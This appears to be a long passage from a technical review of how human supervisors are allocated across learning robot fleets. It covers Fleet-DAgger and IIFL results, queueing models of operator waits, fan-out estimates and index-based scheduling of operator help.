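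The comparison with Random also makes C.U.R. look somewhat better than it is, because Random doesn't prioritize stuck robots. If all ten supervisors change robots every five timesteps, two of the roughly 90 robots without help get it at each timestep. A fallen robot would then wait about 45 timesteps on average for a supervisor, and longer if the supervisors were not always busy. With C.U.R., after the initial period, the next free supervisor goes straight to it. A large part of C.U.R.'s lead over Random during training may come simply from helping fallen robots sooner.

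### What the robots had learned

A further test in the paper's appendix separates the effect of prompt resets from that of learning. After training, Hoque and colleagues ran each final policy for another 10,000 timesteps. The supervisors gave only hard resets, and stuck robots got them immediately, whichever algorithm had trained the policy. The last row shows results for the program that had served as supervisor.

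| Trained with | Humanoid successes | Hard resets | Anymal successes | Hard resets | AllegroHand successes | Hard resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0 | 11,925 | 33 | 1,134 | 70 | 523 |
| Random | 746 | 340 | 207 | 232 | 7,360 | 2,954 |
| Fleet-EnsembleDAgger | 618 | 570 | 257 | 109 | 3,032 | 1,765 |
| Fleet-ThriftyDAgger | not run | not run | not run | not run | 4,296 | 1,398 |
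| C.U.R. | 771 | 289 | 257 | 64 | 6,033 | 2,344 |
| Supervisor program | 894 | 115 | 293 | 1 | 21,609 | 1,202 |

Hoque and colleagues conclude from their training results that allocation matters. The results in this table support that claim much less strongly. On AllegroHand, the policy trained with random allocation achieved 22% more successes than C.U.R.'s, which is far more than the variation between runs. It also dropped the cube more often, but both policies needed about 0.4 hard resets per success. On Humanoid, the difference between 746 and 771 is well within the variation between runs. C.U.R.'s policy did clearly better than Random's only on Anymal, where the policy from the simpler Fleet-EnsembleDAgger matched its number of successes but fell more often.

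Two things could explain why random allocation teaches the robots so well. It has the supervisor act in a fair sample of the states that the robots reach, which is close to what DAgger does, whereas ranking by uncertainty concentrates the supervisor's time on unusual states. It may also have provided more teaching for the same human time. C.U.R. sends supervisors to stuck robots first, and the robots under C.U.R. got stuck often on AllegroHand, so many of the human timesteps went into putting cubes back. Counting the timesteps spent teaching under each algorithm would help to decide between these explanations.

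Hoque and colleagues matched only Random and behaviour cloning to C.U.R.'s human time, so Fleet-EnsembleDAgger and Fleet-ThriftyDAgger may have received less help. Their low scores on AllegroHand are therefore not clear evidence that a poor ranking is worse than none.

The experiments show that how human help is allocated affects how much work a fleet gets done while it is learning. Businesses also care about this, since their robots have customers from the first day. But if the aim is a good final policy, giving help at random is a strong competitor, and it needs no estimate of uncertainty or risk.

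Robots in the same test spent almost no time waiting for a supervisor. For nearly every policy, total idle time was five timesteps per hard reset, which is the length of the reset itself. The cloned Humanoid policy's resets kept the supervisors busy 60% of the time, yet its idle time averaged 5.24 timesteps, so its robots waited about a quarter of a timestep per reset. At that level of demand, at least one of the ten supervisors is nearly always free.

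### How many supervisors, and for how long

Hoque and colleagues then trained C.U.R. fleets of 100 robots with 1, 5, 10, 25 and 50 supervisors. With one supervisor, the robots got stuck faster than the supervisor could reset them, and idle time grew very large. One supervisor can perform at most 2,000 hard resets in 10,000 timesteps, and the cloned Humanoid policy needed almost 12,000. C.U.R. makes this worse because, after the initial period, it sends the supervisor to stuck robots first. As long as there is always a robot to reset, the supervisor never teaches, and the policy that causes the falls doesn't improve.

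Once a policy is good, it needs far fewer supervisors. C.U.R.'s trained Humanoid policy needed 289 hard resets in 10,000 timesteps, which would take about 14% of one supervisor's time. The trained AllegroHand policy would still need more than one supervisor, because its resets took 11,700 timesteps of work. So ten robots per person may be too many during training and too few afterwards.

On the two walking tasks, the robots completed more tasks with more supervisors, but hardly more with 50 than with 25. Ten supervisors gave the highest ROHE, and Hoque and colleagues suggest that larger groups gave help the robots did not need. On AllegroHand, results were much the same with five or more supervisors.

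Fleet-DAgger also varied the minimum length of an intervention between 1 and 500 timesteps, and a minimum of five gave the best ROHE. Supervisors left before the robot was out of trouble when the minimum was one, and stayed after it no longer needed them when the minimum was 20 or more. Very long interventions left other robots stuck for longer and reduced the number of completed tasks. They may also produce less useful data, because a supervisor who stays in control for hundreds of timesteps is effectively recording an ordinary demonstration rather than correcting the robot's mistakes.

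Longer hard resets lowered ROHE, reduced successes and increased idle time. There were also fewer resets, because a robot waiting for one cannot fall again. At the longest setting, 500 timesteps per reset, ten supervisors could perform only 200 resets in the run. This setting is probably closer to many real fleets than the standard five timesteps, because a hard reset can mean sending someone out to a stranded vehicle.

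### Supervisors who lose no time

The best minimum intervention length of five timesteps depends on the model's assumption that supervisors switch between robots instantly and with perfect awareness. A simulated supervisor could visit 2,000 robots in a run and lose no time between them. If a switch takes L timesteps and an intervention lasts I, the supervisor is helping for I/(L + I) of the time. With L at 6, the shortest delay considered for the ThriftyDAgger volunteers, the supervisor would be helping 45% of the time with interventions of five timesteps and 77% with interventions of 20. The best minimum for real people is therefore probably longer than five timesteps, and ten people can look after fewer robots than in the simulation.

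Perfect awareness is just as generous an assumption. The program that supervised Humanoid received 108 numbers describing the body's exact state and could respond within the same timestep. A person has to look at a camera image and work out what has gone wrong, and may need to do so again for every robot. *HECTOR* (2026), a paper on supervising robot fleets over long sequences of tasks, argues that falling back on remote control scales poorly because the operators' workload and the delays both grow with fleet size.

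The model also assumes that all the robots do the same task and that none gets in another's way. *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) relaxes the first assumption. Its system, Sirius-Fleet, uses one policy for a dozen simulated tasks, or for ten tasks with real arms. The system predicts how the scene will develop and alerts a person if the prediction resembles the moments before past interventions or looks unlike anything in the training data. The person then watches the robot and decides whether to take over.

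Sirius-Fleet also adjusts its cut-offs separately for each task, so robots ask for help less often on tasks they have learned to do well. C.U.R.'s cut-offs are fixed, so its robots ask less often only if their estimated uncertainty and risk fall. With people available to take over, Sirius-Fleet's robots succeeded more than 95% of the time on average. But a person had to watch throughout the first of its three training rounds, because the predictors had no interventions to learn from yet.

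### Four arms and two people

Hoque and colleagues also tested C.U.R. on four real robot arms, in two labs half a mile apart. Each arm had to push a cube across a table to a random target, choosing at each timestep which of the cube's four sides to push. Two of the researchers served as supervisors. They steered the arms over the internet with a keyboard, and when a cube reached the edge of the workspace, they did a hard reset by moving it back by hand. Each intervention lasted at least three timesteps, and each run lasted 250.

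Over three runs of each algorithm, C.U.R. had the highest ROHE, the most successes, the fewest hard resets and the least idle time, but only by a small margin. With two people for four arms, the supervisors were under much less pressure than in the simulations. No algorithm's ROHE rose over time, so the fleet showed no sign of learning. Hoque and colleagues think that 250 timesteps were too few to improve a policy that was already fairly good. They also suspect that their measure of uncertainty does not suit human supervisors, because people often have several equally good actions to choose from.

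If the target lies diagonally across the table, pushing the cube right first is as good as pushing it up first, and a supervisor may do either. A policy trained on this data gives each push a probability of one half. For choices between separate actions like these, Fleet-DAgger measures uncertainty by entropy,

H = −Σ p ln p

which is 0 when the policy is sure of one push and ln 4, or about 1.39, when all four are equally likely. Here it is ln 2, or about 0.69, so the robot may ask for help even though it knows two correct answers. More teaching does not bring the entropy down either, because the supervisor keeps choosing both. Such a robot could go on taking a supervisor's time for as long as it works.

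Variance among copies of a policy has the same problem. If some copies steer left round an obstacle and others steer right, the variance is high although every copy has a good plan. A policy trained to minimise the squared gap may instead average left and right and head straight for the obstacle. If all the copies do that, their variance is low and the robot does not ask for help.

### An uncertainty measure that allows for choice

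*IIFL* (Implicit Interactive Fleet Learning), a 2023 paper by Datta, Hoque and colleagues, proposed a different kind of policy and a way to measure its uncertainty. An ordinary policy takes in a state and outputs one action. IIFL's policy takes in a state and a possible action and outputs a number E(s, a), called the energy, which is low for good actions. The robot searches for an action with low energy. At an obstacle, left and right can both have low energy while straight ahead has high energy, so the policy doesn't have to average left and right.

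The energies define a probability for each action:

π(a|s) = e^(−E(s,a)) / Z(s)

Z(s) is the total of e^(−E) over all possible actions, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Datta and colleagues train two copies of the policy on different resamples of the data and measure how far their probabilities differ, using a quantity called the Jeffreys divergence:

D = E₁[ ln(π₁/π₂) ] + E₂[ ln(π₂/π₁) ]

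where E₁ and E₂ are averages over actions drawn from each copy. Suppose there are only two possible actions, left and right. At a familiar obstacle, both copies give each action a probability of 0.5, every logarithm is 0, and so is D. In an unfamiliar state, one copy might give left 0.9 and the other 0.1. D is then about 3.5, and the robot should ask. The measure is high when the copies disagree about which actions are good, and the number of good actions does not matter.

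Computing Z for a robot with many possible movements is very slow, but the formula doesn't require it. Substituting the energies turns the first average into E₁[E₂(s,a) − E₁(s,a)] + ln Z₂ − ln Z₁, where E₁ and E₂ inside the brackets are the energies of the two copies. The second average contains the same two logarithms with opposite signs, so they cancel. This leaves only differences in energy, which the computer can estimate from a sample of actions.

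Datta and colleagues tested the combination in a simple maze. They recorded 100 demonstrations that went above or below an obstacle at random and then along a corridor. When the robots ran, a simulated wind blew across part of the corridor. An ordinary cloned policy averaged the two routes and got stuck at the obstacle. An energy-based policy without interventions got past it but could not recover from the wind. The policy trained with IIFL reached the goal in all 100 attempts.

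### Who gets help, with learning switched off

Another IIFL experiment gives clearer evidence about allocation than Fleet-DAgger's own experiments do. Each of 100 simulated arms had to stack one cube on another, and ten programs acted as supervisors. The programs were of four types, each with its own way of grasping the cube. The policy did not learn during the run, so the results depend only on the policy the robots started with and on which robots got help. In this experiment, ordinary interactive fleet learning means Fleet-EnsembleDAgger.

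| Method | Average reward per robot | Cubes stacked by the fleet | ROHE |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIFL | 784 | 26.7 | 7.84 |
| IIFL with random allocation | 166 | 0 | 1.66 |
| Ordinary interactive fleet learning | 230 | 7.0 | 2.30 |

IIFL's ROHE can be calculated from its totals. Its 100 robots earned a total reward of 78,426. All ten supervisors worked for the full 10,000 timesteps, which adds up to 100,000 timesteps of human work, or 1,000 units of 100 timesteps. Dividing the reward by 1,000 and multiplying by 0.1, the ratio of supervisors to robots, gives a ROHE of 7.84.

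With the same policy and the same amount of human time, the robots earned nearly five times as much reward when supervisors helped the most uncertain robots as when they helped robots chosen at random. This may be partly because random priorities change at every timestep, so a supervisor is likely to leave an arm after five timesteps, with the cube still on the table, while an uncertain robot may keep its supervisor for longer. Still, the result shows that the choice of which robots to help can greatly affect how much work the robots do during a run, even when random help would teach a policy just as well.

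With only two types of supervisor, IIFL stacked 17.7 cubes against 9.3 for ordinary interactive fleet learning, but results varied widely between runs, so its lead was less certain. On three other simulated tasks, where all the supervisors acted alike, IIFL matched or beat the alternatives on nearly every measure. An energy-based policy therefore seems to help even when supervisors don't disagree.

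The real-world test again used four arms and two people, with an obstacle added to the middle of each table. When both routes around the obstacle were equally long, one person always pushed the cube clockwise and the other anticlockwise. Each run lasted 150 timesteps, and the figures are averages over three runs.

| Method | Successes | Hard resets | ROHE |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIFL | 36.3 | 37.0 | 0.71 |
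| Energy-based policy, resets only | 20.3 | 35.3 | not given |
| Ordinary interactive fleet learning | 7.0 | 47.3 | 0.13 |
| Ordinary cloned policy, resets only | 2.0 | 51.0 | not given |

Even without interventions, the energy-based policy reached the target almost three times as often as the ordinary policy did with them. When supervisors demonstrate different solutions, a policy that can represent more than one may therefore help more than extra human attention. Interventions still increased the energy-based policy's successes by 79%. The abstract describes IIFL's ROHE as "4.5× higher", which counts only the increase, since 0.71 is about 5.5 times 0.13.

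Most of the human effort in this test went into resetting the robots. If Datta and colleagues measured human time in tens of timesteps, as in the earlier test with arms, the ROHE implies that the two people worked for about 256 of their 300 available timesteps with IIFL. The 37 hard resets, at five timesteps each, took 185 of those. That leaves roughly 70 timesteps of teaching for the whole fleet, and by the same calculation ordinary interactive fleet learning had only about half as many. IIFL did not reduce the number of resets, which Datta and colleagues attribute to the short runs.

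The energy-based policy needs much more computation than an ordinary policy. On one graphics processor, choosing actions for 100 robots took about half a second, 82 times as long as with an ordinary policy, and estimating their uncertainty took another second, 340 times as long. This delay is acceptable for an arm that pushes a block every few seconds but too long for a car in traffic. More processors would reduce it. Using five copies instead of two raised the correlation between the uncertainty measure and the difference between the robot's action and the expert's from 0.69 to 0.80, but took 2.6 times as long.

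*Diff-DAgger* (Lee, Kang and Kuo, 2024) does without the extra copies. It uses a diffusion policy, a type of network that learns to turn random noise into a sequence of actions and can represent several good solutions to a task. After the robot has chosen its actions, the computer adds noise to them and tests how well the network can remove it. The error tends to be small in a familiar state, whichever solution the robot picked, and larger in an unfamiliar one. The robot asks for help when, for several timesteps in a row, the error is above a high quantile of the errors on the training data.

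In simulated tasks with camera images, this rule was better than the alternatives at predicting which attempts would fail. Its F1 score, which rises with failures caught and falls with false alarms, was 43% higher than EnsembleDAgger's and 23% higher than ThriftyDAgger's, with all three using diffusion policies. Fewer false alarms would be especially valuable in a fleet, where each one can keep a supervisor from a robot that is in trouble. In Lee and colleagues' tests, however, robots did not compete for the expert, who took over at every request and finished the task.

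## How long a robot waits for a shared operator

Fleet-DAgger's stuck robots hardly waited, because at least one of their ten supervisors was nearly always free. A person who supervises ten robots alone has no colleagues to help when several get stuck at once. Qiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Reverse to Advance* that ten of their robot arms would keep one person busy for between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. These percentages are fairly low, but they don't measure how long a robot would wait.

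### Why a low average does not mean short waits

Qiao and colleagues' robot arms learn a hard task, such as fitting a disk over a rod, from recordings of the easy reverse task played backwards. An arm alternates between putting the disk on and taking it off, so each attempt leaves the objects where the next one needs them. This automatic reset worked in 80% to 95% of cycles. When it failed, the arm stopped and a person did a hard reset by putting the objects back.

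They timed single arms and scaled the result up to N robots:

utilisation = N × T_int / T_auto

T_int is the time a person spent on resets during a run, and T_auto is the length of the run. An arm that handled test tubes needed 42 seconds of help in 1,365 seconds, so ten of them would need 30.8% of one person's time. The disk arm needed 21 seconds in 2,472, so ten of those would need 8.5%.

Qiao and colleagues did not run a fleet, and they warn that these averages put no limit on simultaneous alerts or on waits. If ten robots each need one minute of help every half hour, the operator is busy 33% of the time. No robot waits if the requests come three minutes apart, but if all ten come at once, the average wait is 4.5 minutes and the last robot waits nine. Waits also depend on the length of each job. Twenty one-minute jobs an hour take up 33% of the operator's time, as does one twenty-minute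 job an hour, but a robot that asks just after the twenty-minute job starts waits twenty times as long as one that asks just after a one-minute job starts.

The estimate also depends heavily on whether help includes the time a person takes to reach the robot. The disk arm's resets failed in 20% of cycles, so its 60 collection episodes would include about 12 failures, and the 21 seconds of help comes to less than two seconds per failure. That is enough time to pick up a disk, but not to notice an alert and walk to the arm. If noticing and walking added 30 seconds to each failure, the arm would need 381 seconds of help per run, and ten such arms would need 154% of one person's time.

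The figures cover only the 17 to 41 minutes per task that the arms spent collecting data. Training took 10 to 11 hours and needed no human help. Qiao and colleagues suggest staggering the arms so that some train while others collect data, but they have not measured how much this would help.

### A queue of robots that stop

Factories had the same problem with machines that break down and share one repairer. The standard model of that situation, the machine-repair queue, makes these assumptions:

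- Each robot works alone for a random time, 1/λ minutes on average. Its chance of asking for help in the next minute does not depend on how long it has been working.
- Help takes a random time, b minutes on average, and is as likely to end in the next minute whether it has just begun or has gone on for a while.
- One supervisor helps the robots in the order in which they asked.
- A robot stands still from the moment it asks until the help ends, so it makes no further requests in that time.
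- One robot's troubles have nothing to do with another's.

Sztrik (2001), in *Finite-Source Queueing Systems and their Applications*, derives the average wait by counting requests in two ways. Each robot goes through a cycle of working, waiting and getting help, which takes 1/λ + W + b minutes on average, where W is the mean wait before help starts. N robots therefore make N / (1/λ + W + b) requests a minute. A supervisor who is busy for a share U of the time completes U/b requests a minute. In the long run these rates must be equal, so

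W = Nb/U − 1/λ − b

The supervisor is busy whenever at least one robot needs help, so U = 1 − P₀, where P₀ is the share of time in which none does:

P₀ = 1 / Σ [N! / (N − n)!] (λb)ⁿ

with the sum running from n = 0 to N. Suppose each robot works for ten minutes on average and help takes one minute, so that λb is 0.1. For five robots, the sum is 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.06 + 0.012 + 0.0012 = 1.7732. P₀ is then 0.564, U is 0.436, and the mean wait is 5/0.436 − 10 − 1, or about 0.47 minutes.

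A simpler way to get the same numbers is to add the robots one at a time. This method uses the arrival theorem, which Pattipati (2004) explains in *Stochastic Models for the Analysis of Computer Systems And Communication Networks*. According to the theorem, a robot that asks for help finds, on average, as many robots already stopped as there are on average in a fleet with one robot fewer. A single robot never waits. It is stopped for one minute in every 11, or 0.091 of the time, so in a fleet of two, a robot that asks for help finds an average of 0.091 robots ahead of it and waits an average of 0.091 minutes. Each of the two is then stopped for 1.091 minutes in every 11.091, so an average of 0.197 robots are stopped, and the mean wait in a fleet of three is therefore 0.197 minutes. Continuing like this gives the following table, in which the stopped robots include the one getting help.

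| Robots | Supervisor busy | Mean wait (minutes) | Robots stopped | Robots working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44% | 0.47 | 0.6 | 4.4 |
| 8 | 66% | 1.09 | 1.4 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 79% | 1.73 | 2.1 | 7.9 |
| 11 | 84% | 2.15 | 2.6 | 8.4 |
| 15 | 96% | 4.57 | 5.4 | 9.6 |
| 20 | 99.8% | 9.04 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Doubling the fleet from 10 robots to 20 puts only two more robots to work. The supervisor can complete at most one request a minute, and each completed request lets a robot work for ten minutes, so no more than ten robots can be working on average, regardless of fleet size. The queue does not grow forever, because a waiting robot cannot make another request.

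Individual waits vary a lot. With ten robots, 27% of requests get help at once, but about 8% wait for more than five minutes.

The model fits the one set of measured waits for a small fleet fairly well. With the working and helping times from the ThriftyDAgger user study, it predicts mean waits of 9.6 steps for ThriftyDAgger (9.8 measured), 12.0 for LazyDAgger (11.1 measured) and 6.2 for SafeDAgger (5.2 measured).

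The lecture notes *Machine-repairmen problem* show that the results depend only on the average working time, not on how working times vary around it. Variation in help times does affect the wait. If help always took one minute, the mean wait with ten robots would fall from 1.73 minutes to 1.18. If nine requests in ten took half a minute and the tenth took five and a half, the average help time would still be one minute, but the mean wait would rise to 2.2 minutes. A few very difficult requests can therefore lengthen waits across the fleet even when most requests are easy.

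The least realistic assumption is probably that robots run into trouble independently. One event can stop many of them at once, as a power cut did to San Francisco's robotaxis.

### Stopping or carrying on

The model describes robots that stop and wait, as ThriftyDAgger's did. Fleet-DAgger's uncertain robots carry on, which saves time if all goes well. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a robot in difficulty fails at a steady rate of 5% a minute. The chance that it fails within t minutes is

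1 − e^(−0.05t)

If a robot carries on while it waits, its chance of failing is about 8% over a wait of 1.7 minutes, the average with ten robots, and about 36% over nine minutes, the average with twenty. Each extra minute of carrying on gains at most a minute of work, so at this failure rate the risk is worth taking only if a failure loses less than about 20 minutes of work. That may well be true when a warehouse robot drops a soft toy, but not when a car hits someone.

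Robots that carry on while waiting for help also change the queue, which gets shorter when they recover by themselves and longer when they fail. By a rough calculation, if no robot recovers by itself and helping one takes three minutes if it has failed and one minute if it hasn't, the mean wait with ten robots is about three minutes, compared with 1.7 minutes when robots stop and wait. The wait grows because failures lengthen the queue and longer waits cause more failures. If helping a failed robot takes five minutes, the supervisor is almost never free and the mean wait is around 20 minutes.

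### Fan-out: how many robots one person can handle

Researchers in human–robot interaction were estimating the limits of a single supervisor well before robots learned from interventions. They call the number of robots that one person can handle the fan-out. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, calculate it from two times. Neglect time is how long a person can ignore a robot before its performance falls below a chosen threshold, and interaction time is how long the person needs to bring it back to its best. Then

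fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

A robot that works for ten minutes and then needs one minute of help has a fan-out of 11, because the supervisor can help ten others while it works. Sztrik gets the same number for the machine-repair queue and explains that one person could serve 11 machines without any of them waiting if every working time and repair time were exactly average. When the times are random, each of 11 robots waits an average of 2.15 minutes for help, so Crandall and colleagues present fan-out as an upper bound. Fan-out also depends on the performance threshold, since a manager who demands better performance has to accept shorter neglect times and therefore fewer robots.

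In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood (2004) directly measured fan-out, the average number of robots one person keeps moving at once. They gave each of eight people 18 simulated robots to search a maze with. When obstacles covered 35% of the maze, people kept 1.5 robots moving if the robots stopped at every obstacle, 2.9 if the robots could bounce off, and 5.1 if they could plan a path around whatever they sensed nearby. When obstacles covered 22% of the maze, the figures were 1.8, 3.4 and 9.1. Better robots and easier surroundings both raised fan-out, but even in the best case about half of the robots were idle on average.

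Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time by leaving a robot alone until it got stuck. The times were too long, because people step in earlier when they see a dead end coming or do not trust the robot. In a robot-gated fleet, the supervisor is supposed to wait for a request, so the time until a person steps in should be closer to the time until the robot gets stuck. But a supervisor who has seen a few robots fail without asking for help may go back to checking on them.

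Estimates from single robots can also understate how well a team will perform. Crandall and colleagues used them to predict how quickly people with three robots would finish a search, then tested 24 people. The predictions were close in simple mazes. In complicated mazes, teams of mostly robots that needed frequent instructions finished sooner than predicted, because people had left robots in different parts of the maze and ignored any robot that had no target nearby. This worked because any robot could collect any target, whereas a robotaxi carrying a passenger cannot leave the trip to another car.

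Cummings and Mitchell add waiting to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Their experiment shows that the machine-repair queue leaves out a large part of the delay. Twelve people each supervised four simulated aircraft. When an aircraft had to queue, it waited 35 seconds on average, and the operator then took 82 seconds to deal with its problem. When the operator didn't notice that an aircraft needed attention, the delay averaged 264 seconds. Including the waits lowered the estimated fan-out by 36%, even with the most automated controls.

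Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which people who were busy more than 70% of the time performed significantly worse. In the example with one-minute jobs, adding a ninth robot pushes the supervisor's busy time above 70%. Eight is therefore a more sensible limit than 11, and it keeps the mean wait close to a minute.

### Boats that decide whether to join the queue

A robot that sees a long queue could also decide to manage without help. Queueing theorists call this balking, after the customer who looks at the line and leaves. In the classic model, which Naor published in 1969, a customer who finds n others in the system joins if

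R − nC/μ ≥ 0

where R is the value of being served, C is the cost of waiting for a minute and 1/μ is the average service time. If help is worth 6 points to a robot, waiting costs 2 points a minute and help takes a minute, the robot joins when there are at most three others.

Raeissi and Farinelli (2018), in *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction*, object that this rule ignores what may happen to a robot that goes on alone. They instead had robots learn when to balk. In their simulation, five boats monitor water at 30 places, and one supervisor answers their requests in order. Boats sometimes run into one of three problems. A boat that carries on without help fails with probability 0.9 when its battery is low, 0.4 when it has to cross a dangerous area and 0.2 when it is about to lose its connection. A failed boat takes up more of the supervisor's time than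 one that asked for help straight away.

Problems arise at a rate of 0.25 per unit of time, and the supervisor can solve them at a rate of 0.27. If every boat always asked for help, the supervisor would have almost no spare time.

Each boat knows its own condition, including the type of problem, and how many places it still has to visit. In the best version it also knows how many boats are waiting. It learns by Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of how well each choice has worked out in each situation and adjusts the entries after every attempt. Joining the queue earns 1 point minus an amount that grows with the length of the queue and the time the help takes. Going on alone earns 0.3 points if it succeeds. If it fails, the reward is

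−2 (μ/λ) + N_q

where N_q is the number of boats waiting. With the simulation's rates, a failure when the queue is empty costs 2.16 points, but a failure when three boats are waiting earns 0.84. The formula thus rewards a boat for staying out of a long queue even when it then fails. This may help to keep the queue short, but it would be a dangerous way to train a robot whose failures can hurt people.

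Raeissi and Farinelli compared these boats with four alternatives. In two, the boats always asked for help, and the supervisor took either the oldest request or the one with the shortest job. In the third, the boats learned when to balk but could not see the queue. In the fourth, a single learner made the decisions for all five boats and knew the condition of each.

Over 30 test runs, the boats that could see the queue had the least idle time, up to 68% less than when every boat asked for help and requests were answered in the order they arrived. They waited 40% less and earned 56% more reward than the boats that could not see the queue. The single learner had more information than the boats that could see the queue but did worse. It had to learn from over a million possible situations, many of which differed only in which of the identical boats were waiting.

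If the 68% and the 40% describe the same runs, boats that had no information about the queue had about half the idle time of boats that always asked. In that case, much of the gain came from letting boats with minor problems carry on, and the rest came from using the queue's length. A fixed rule, such as asking only when the battery is low, might have achieved a good part of the gain without learning, but Raeissi and Farinelli did not test one.

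### When not asking helps the team

The gains are large because waits fall steeply when an overloaded supervisor gets fewer requests. In the earlier example with 20 robots, halving the number of requests cuts the mean wait from 9.0 minutes to 2.8. A robot that balks also shortens the wait for every robot that would have queued behind it. The customers in Naor's model ignore this benefit because they consider only their own wait.

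But a failed attempt comes back to the supervisor as a bigger job. Balking saves the supervisor time on average only if

chance of failure × time to fix a failure < time to help now

A boat about to lose its connection has a 20% chance of failure, so it should go on alone if fixing a failure would take less than five times as long as helping now. The limit is 2.5 times for a boat at the edge of a dangerous area and 1.1 times for one with a low battery, which should therefore nearly always ask. When the queue is long, the boat's own wait can justify somewhat more risk than these limits allow. In a fleet that learns from interventions, going on alone also means the shared policy has one fewer demonstration to learn from.

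Raeissi and Farinelli consider the extra failures acceptable because a failure in their simulation only causes a delay. They also trained the boats under steady conditions, where the chance of failure did not depend on the length of the queue. On a real lake, the queue may be longest in a storm, when many boats are in trouble and going on alone is most dangerous. If the storm raises the chance of failure from 20% to 60%, boats trained in calm weather will still leave the queue as if the risk were 20%, and they will leave most often when the supervisor has the least time to rescue them.

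## Which waiting request should be answered first

Raeissi and Farinelli's boats could decide whether to join the queue, but the supervisor still answered their requests in order of arrival. That order can waste a lot of time. If a robot that needs ten minutes of help asks just before one that needs a single minute, the second robot waits ten minutes. If the supervisor helped the second robot first, the first would wait only one minute. But a supervisor with a dozen robots rarely has time to work out the best order, so several researchers have tried letting a computer choose.

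### Copying the operator's choices

Most people can keep track of four robots but not twelve. In *Scaled Autonomy*, Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019) therefore recorded which of four robots a person chose to control at each moment and trained a network to predict those choices. When the same person then supervises twelve robots, the computer gives that person control of whichever robot the network ranks highest.

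The network gives each robot a score φ(sᵢ) that depends only on that robot's state. The chance that the person chooses robot i is then

P(i) = e^φ(sᵢ) / Σ e^φ(sⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the robots. If four robots score 2, 1, 0 and 0, the chances are 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%. Training adjusts the network until the recorded choices are as probable as possible.

A simpler method would label the chosen robot as needing help and the others as not needing it. When two robots are in trouble and the operator can help only one, this method would mislabel the other. Swamy and colleagues compared the two methods using a simulated operator whose true scores they knew. After training on four robots, their network picked, from among twelve, the robot with the highest true score 79% of the time, compared with 32% for the simpler method.

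They then had twelve people steer simulated robots through three rooms of a video game, avoiding hazards and collecting health packs. Each person first corrected a single robot to train the robots' policy, then managed four robots while the computer recorded which robots they chose, and finally managed twelve. With twelve, they sometimes chose which robot to steer and sometimes let the network choose one every 15 timesteps. The robots earned more reward when the network chose, and a difference that large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand studies.

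The network did not clearly help the robots learn. Policies retrained on the new demonstrations were only slightly better when the network had chosen which requests to answer first, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Similarly, in Fleet-DAgger's tests, how human help was allocated affected the work done during a run more than the quality of the final policy.

Participants also found the robots easier to guide with the network's help (4.5 against 2.9 on a scale from 1 to 7) and felt more successful (3.9 against 2.3). After seeing their scores, they rated their success 3.3 with the network's help and 2.9 without it, too close to show a clear difference. In a pilot, the screen showed all the robots and highlighted the suggested one, but people tended to find this confusing and preferred automatic switching.

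Swamy and colleagues point out that a network trained this way can at best match the operator it copies. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) reports that novices step in early, while more experienced people wait until the robot meets an obstacle. Experts also guide the robot away from places where it fails, while the others often send it on needless detours. So a network trained on a novice's choices would keep sending the novice to robots that an expert would leave alone.

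The scores also reflect the robots' current weaknesses. One participant's network favoured robots near the goal because the policy the participant had trained tended to fail there. If retraining fixes that weakness, the scores will be out of date. Habits formed with a small fleet also may not suit a large one. With four robots, an operator can reasonably spend a minute on a slow rescue, but with twelve, other robots are more likely to need help during that minute. Swamy and colleagues leave to future work the case where operators change their strategy as the fleet grows.

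### A price for the operator's time

The alternative is to calculate what help would achieve. Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance*, model delivery robots that cross a city through a series of waypoints. At each timestep, a robot may reach the next waypoint, stay where it is or get stuck, with probabilities that depend on whether an operator is helping. A stuck robot stays stuck until someone helps. In their simulations, each timestep adds a penalty of 2 for a robot that is still working and 4 for one that is stuck, plus 0.75 if an operator is helping. The aim is to keep the total penalty low.

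Finding the best allocation exactly is practical only for the smallest fleets. A robot with seven tasks can be in 15 states, since it may be working or stuck on each task, or finished with all seven. Ten such robots have 15¹⁰ possible combinations of states, or nearly 600 billion.

Dahiya and colleagues therefore treat the fleet as a restless bandit. In the classic bandit problem, a gambler chooses between slot machines, and only the machine in play changes its state. In a restless bandit, the others change too, as robots do when no one is helping them. The mathematician Peter Whittle proposed an index method as a shortcut for such problems in the 1980s. According to the review *Markovian restless bandits and index policies* (2026), it caught on slowly, but such methods are now popular because they are intuitive and manageable to compute, and they often perform well.

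Whittle's shortcut looks at each robot separately and imagines a charge of λ for every timestep of the operator's attention. The lowest total cost from state x is then

V(x) = min { C(x, 0) + γ E[V(x′)],  C(x, 1) + λ + γ E[V(x″)] }

The first option is to leave the robot alone for one timestep, and the second is to help it. C is the cost of that timestep, x′ and x″ are the states that may follow, and γ is again a discount factor. Help is usually worthwhile when λ is zero but not when it is very high. The Whittle index of a state is the charge λ at which the two options are equally good. The operators help the robots with the highest positive indices.

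Suppose three robots are on their last task, γ is 0.99, and an operator's help would give each a 60% chance of finishing at each timestep. Without help, the first robot has a 30% chance of finishing at each timestep and never gets stuck. Its expected cost is 2 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.7), or 6.5, without help and (2.75 + λ) / (1 − 0.99 × 0.4) with help. These costs are equal when λ is about 1.2, which is the robot's index. The second robot is the same except that it also has a 30% chance of getting stuck at each timestep, and its index is about 3.1. The third is already stuck, and its index is about 237.

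The last figure is so high because a stuck robot left alone would incur a penalty of 4 per timestep forever. If help had only a 30% chance of getting it to the goal at each timestep, its index would be about 118. So among stuck robots that are otherwise alike, the operator first helps the one that is quickest to rescue.

### When the index exists, and how well it works

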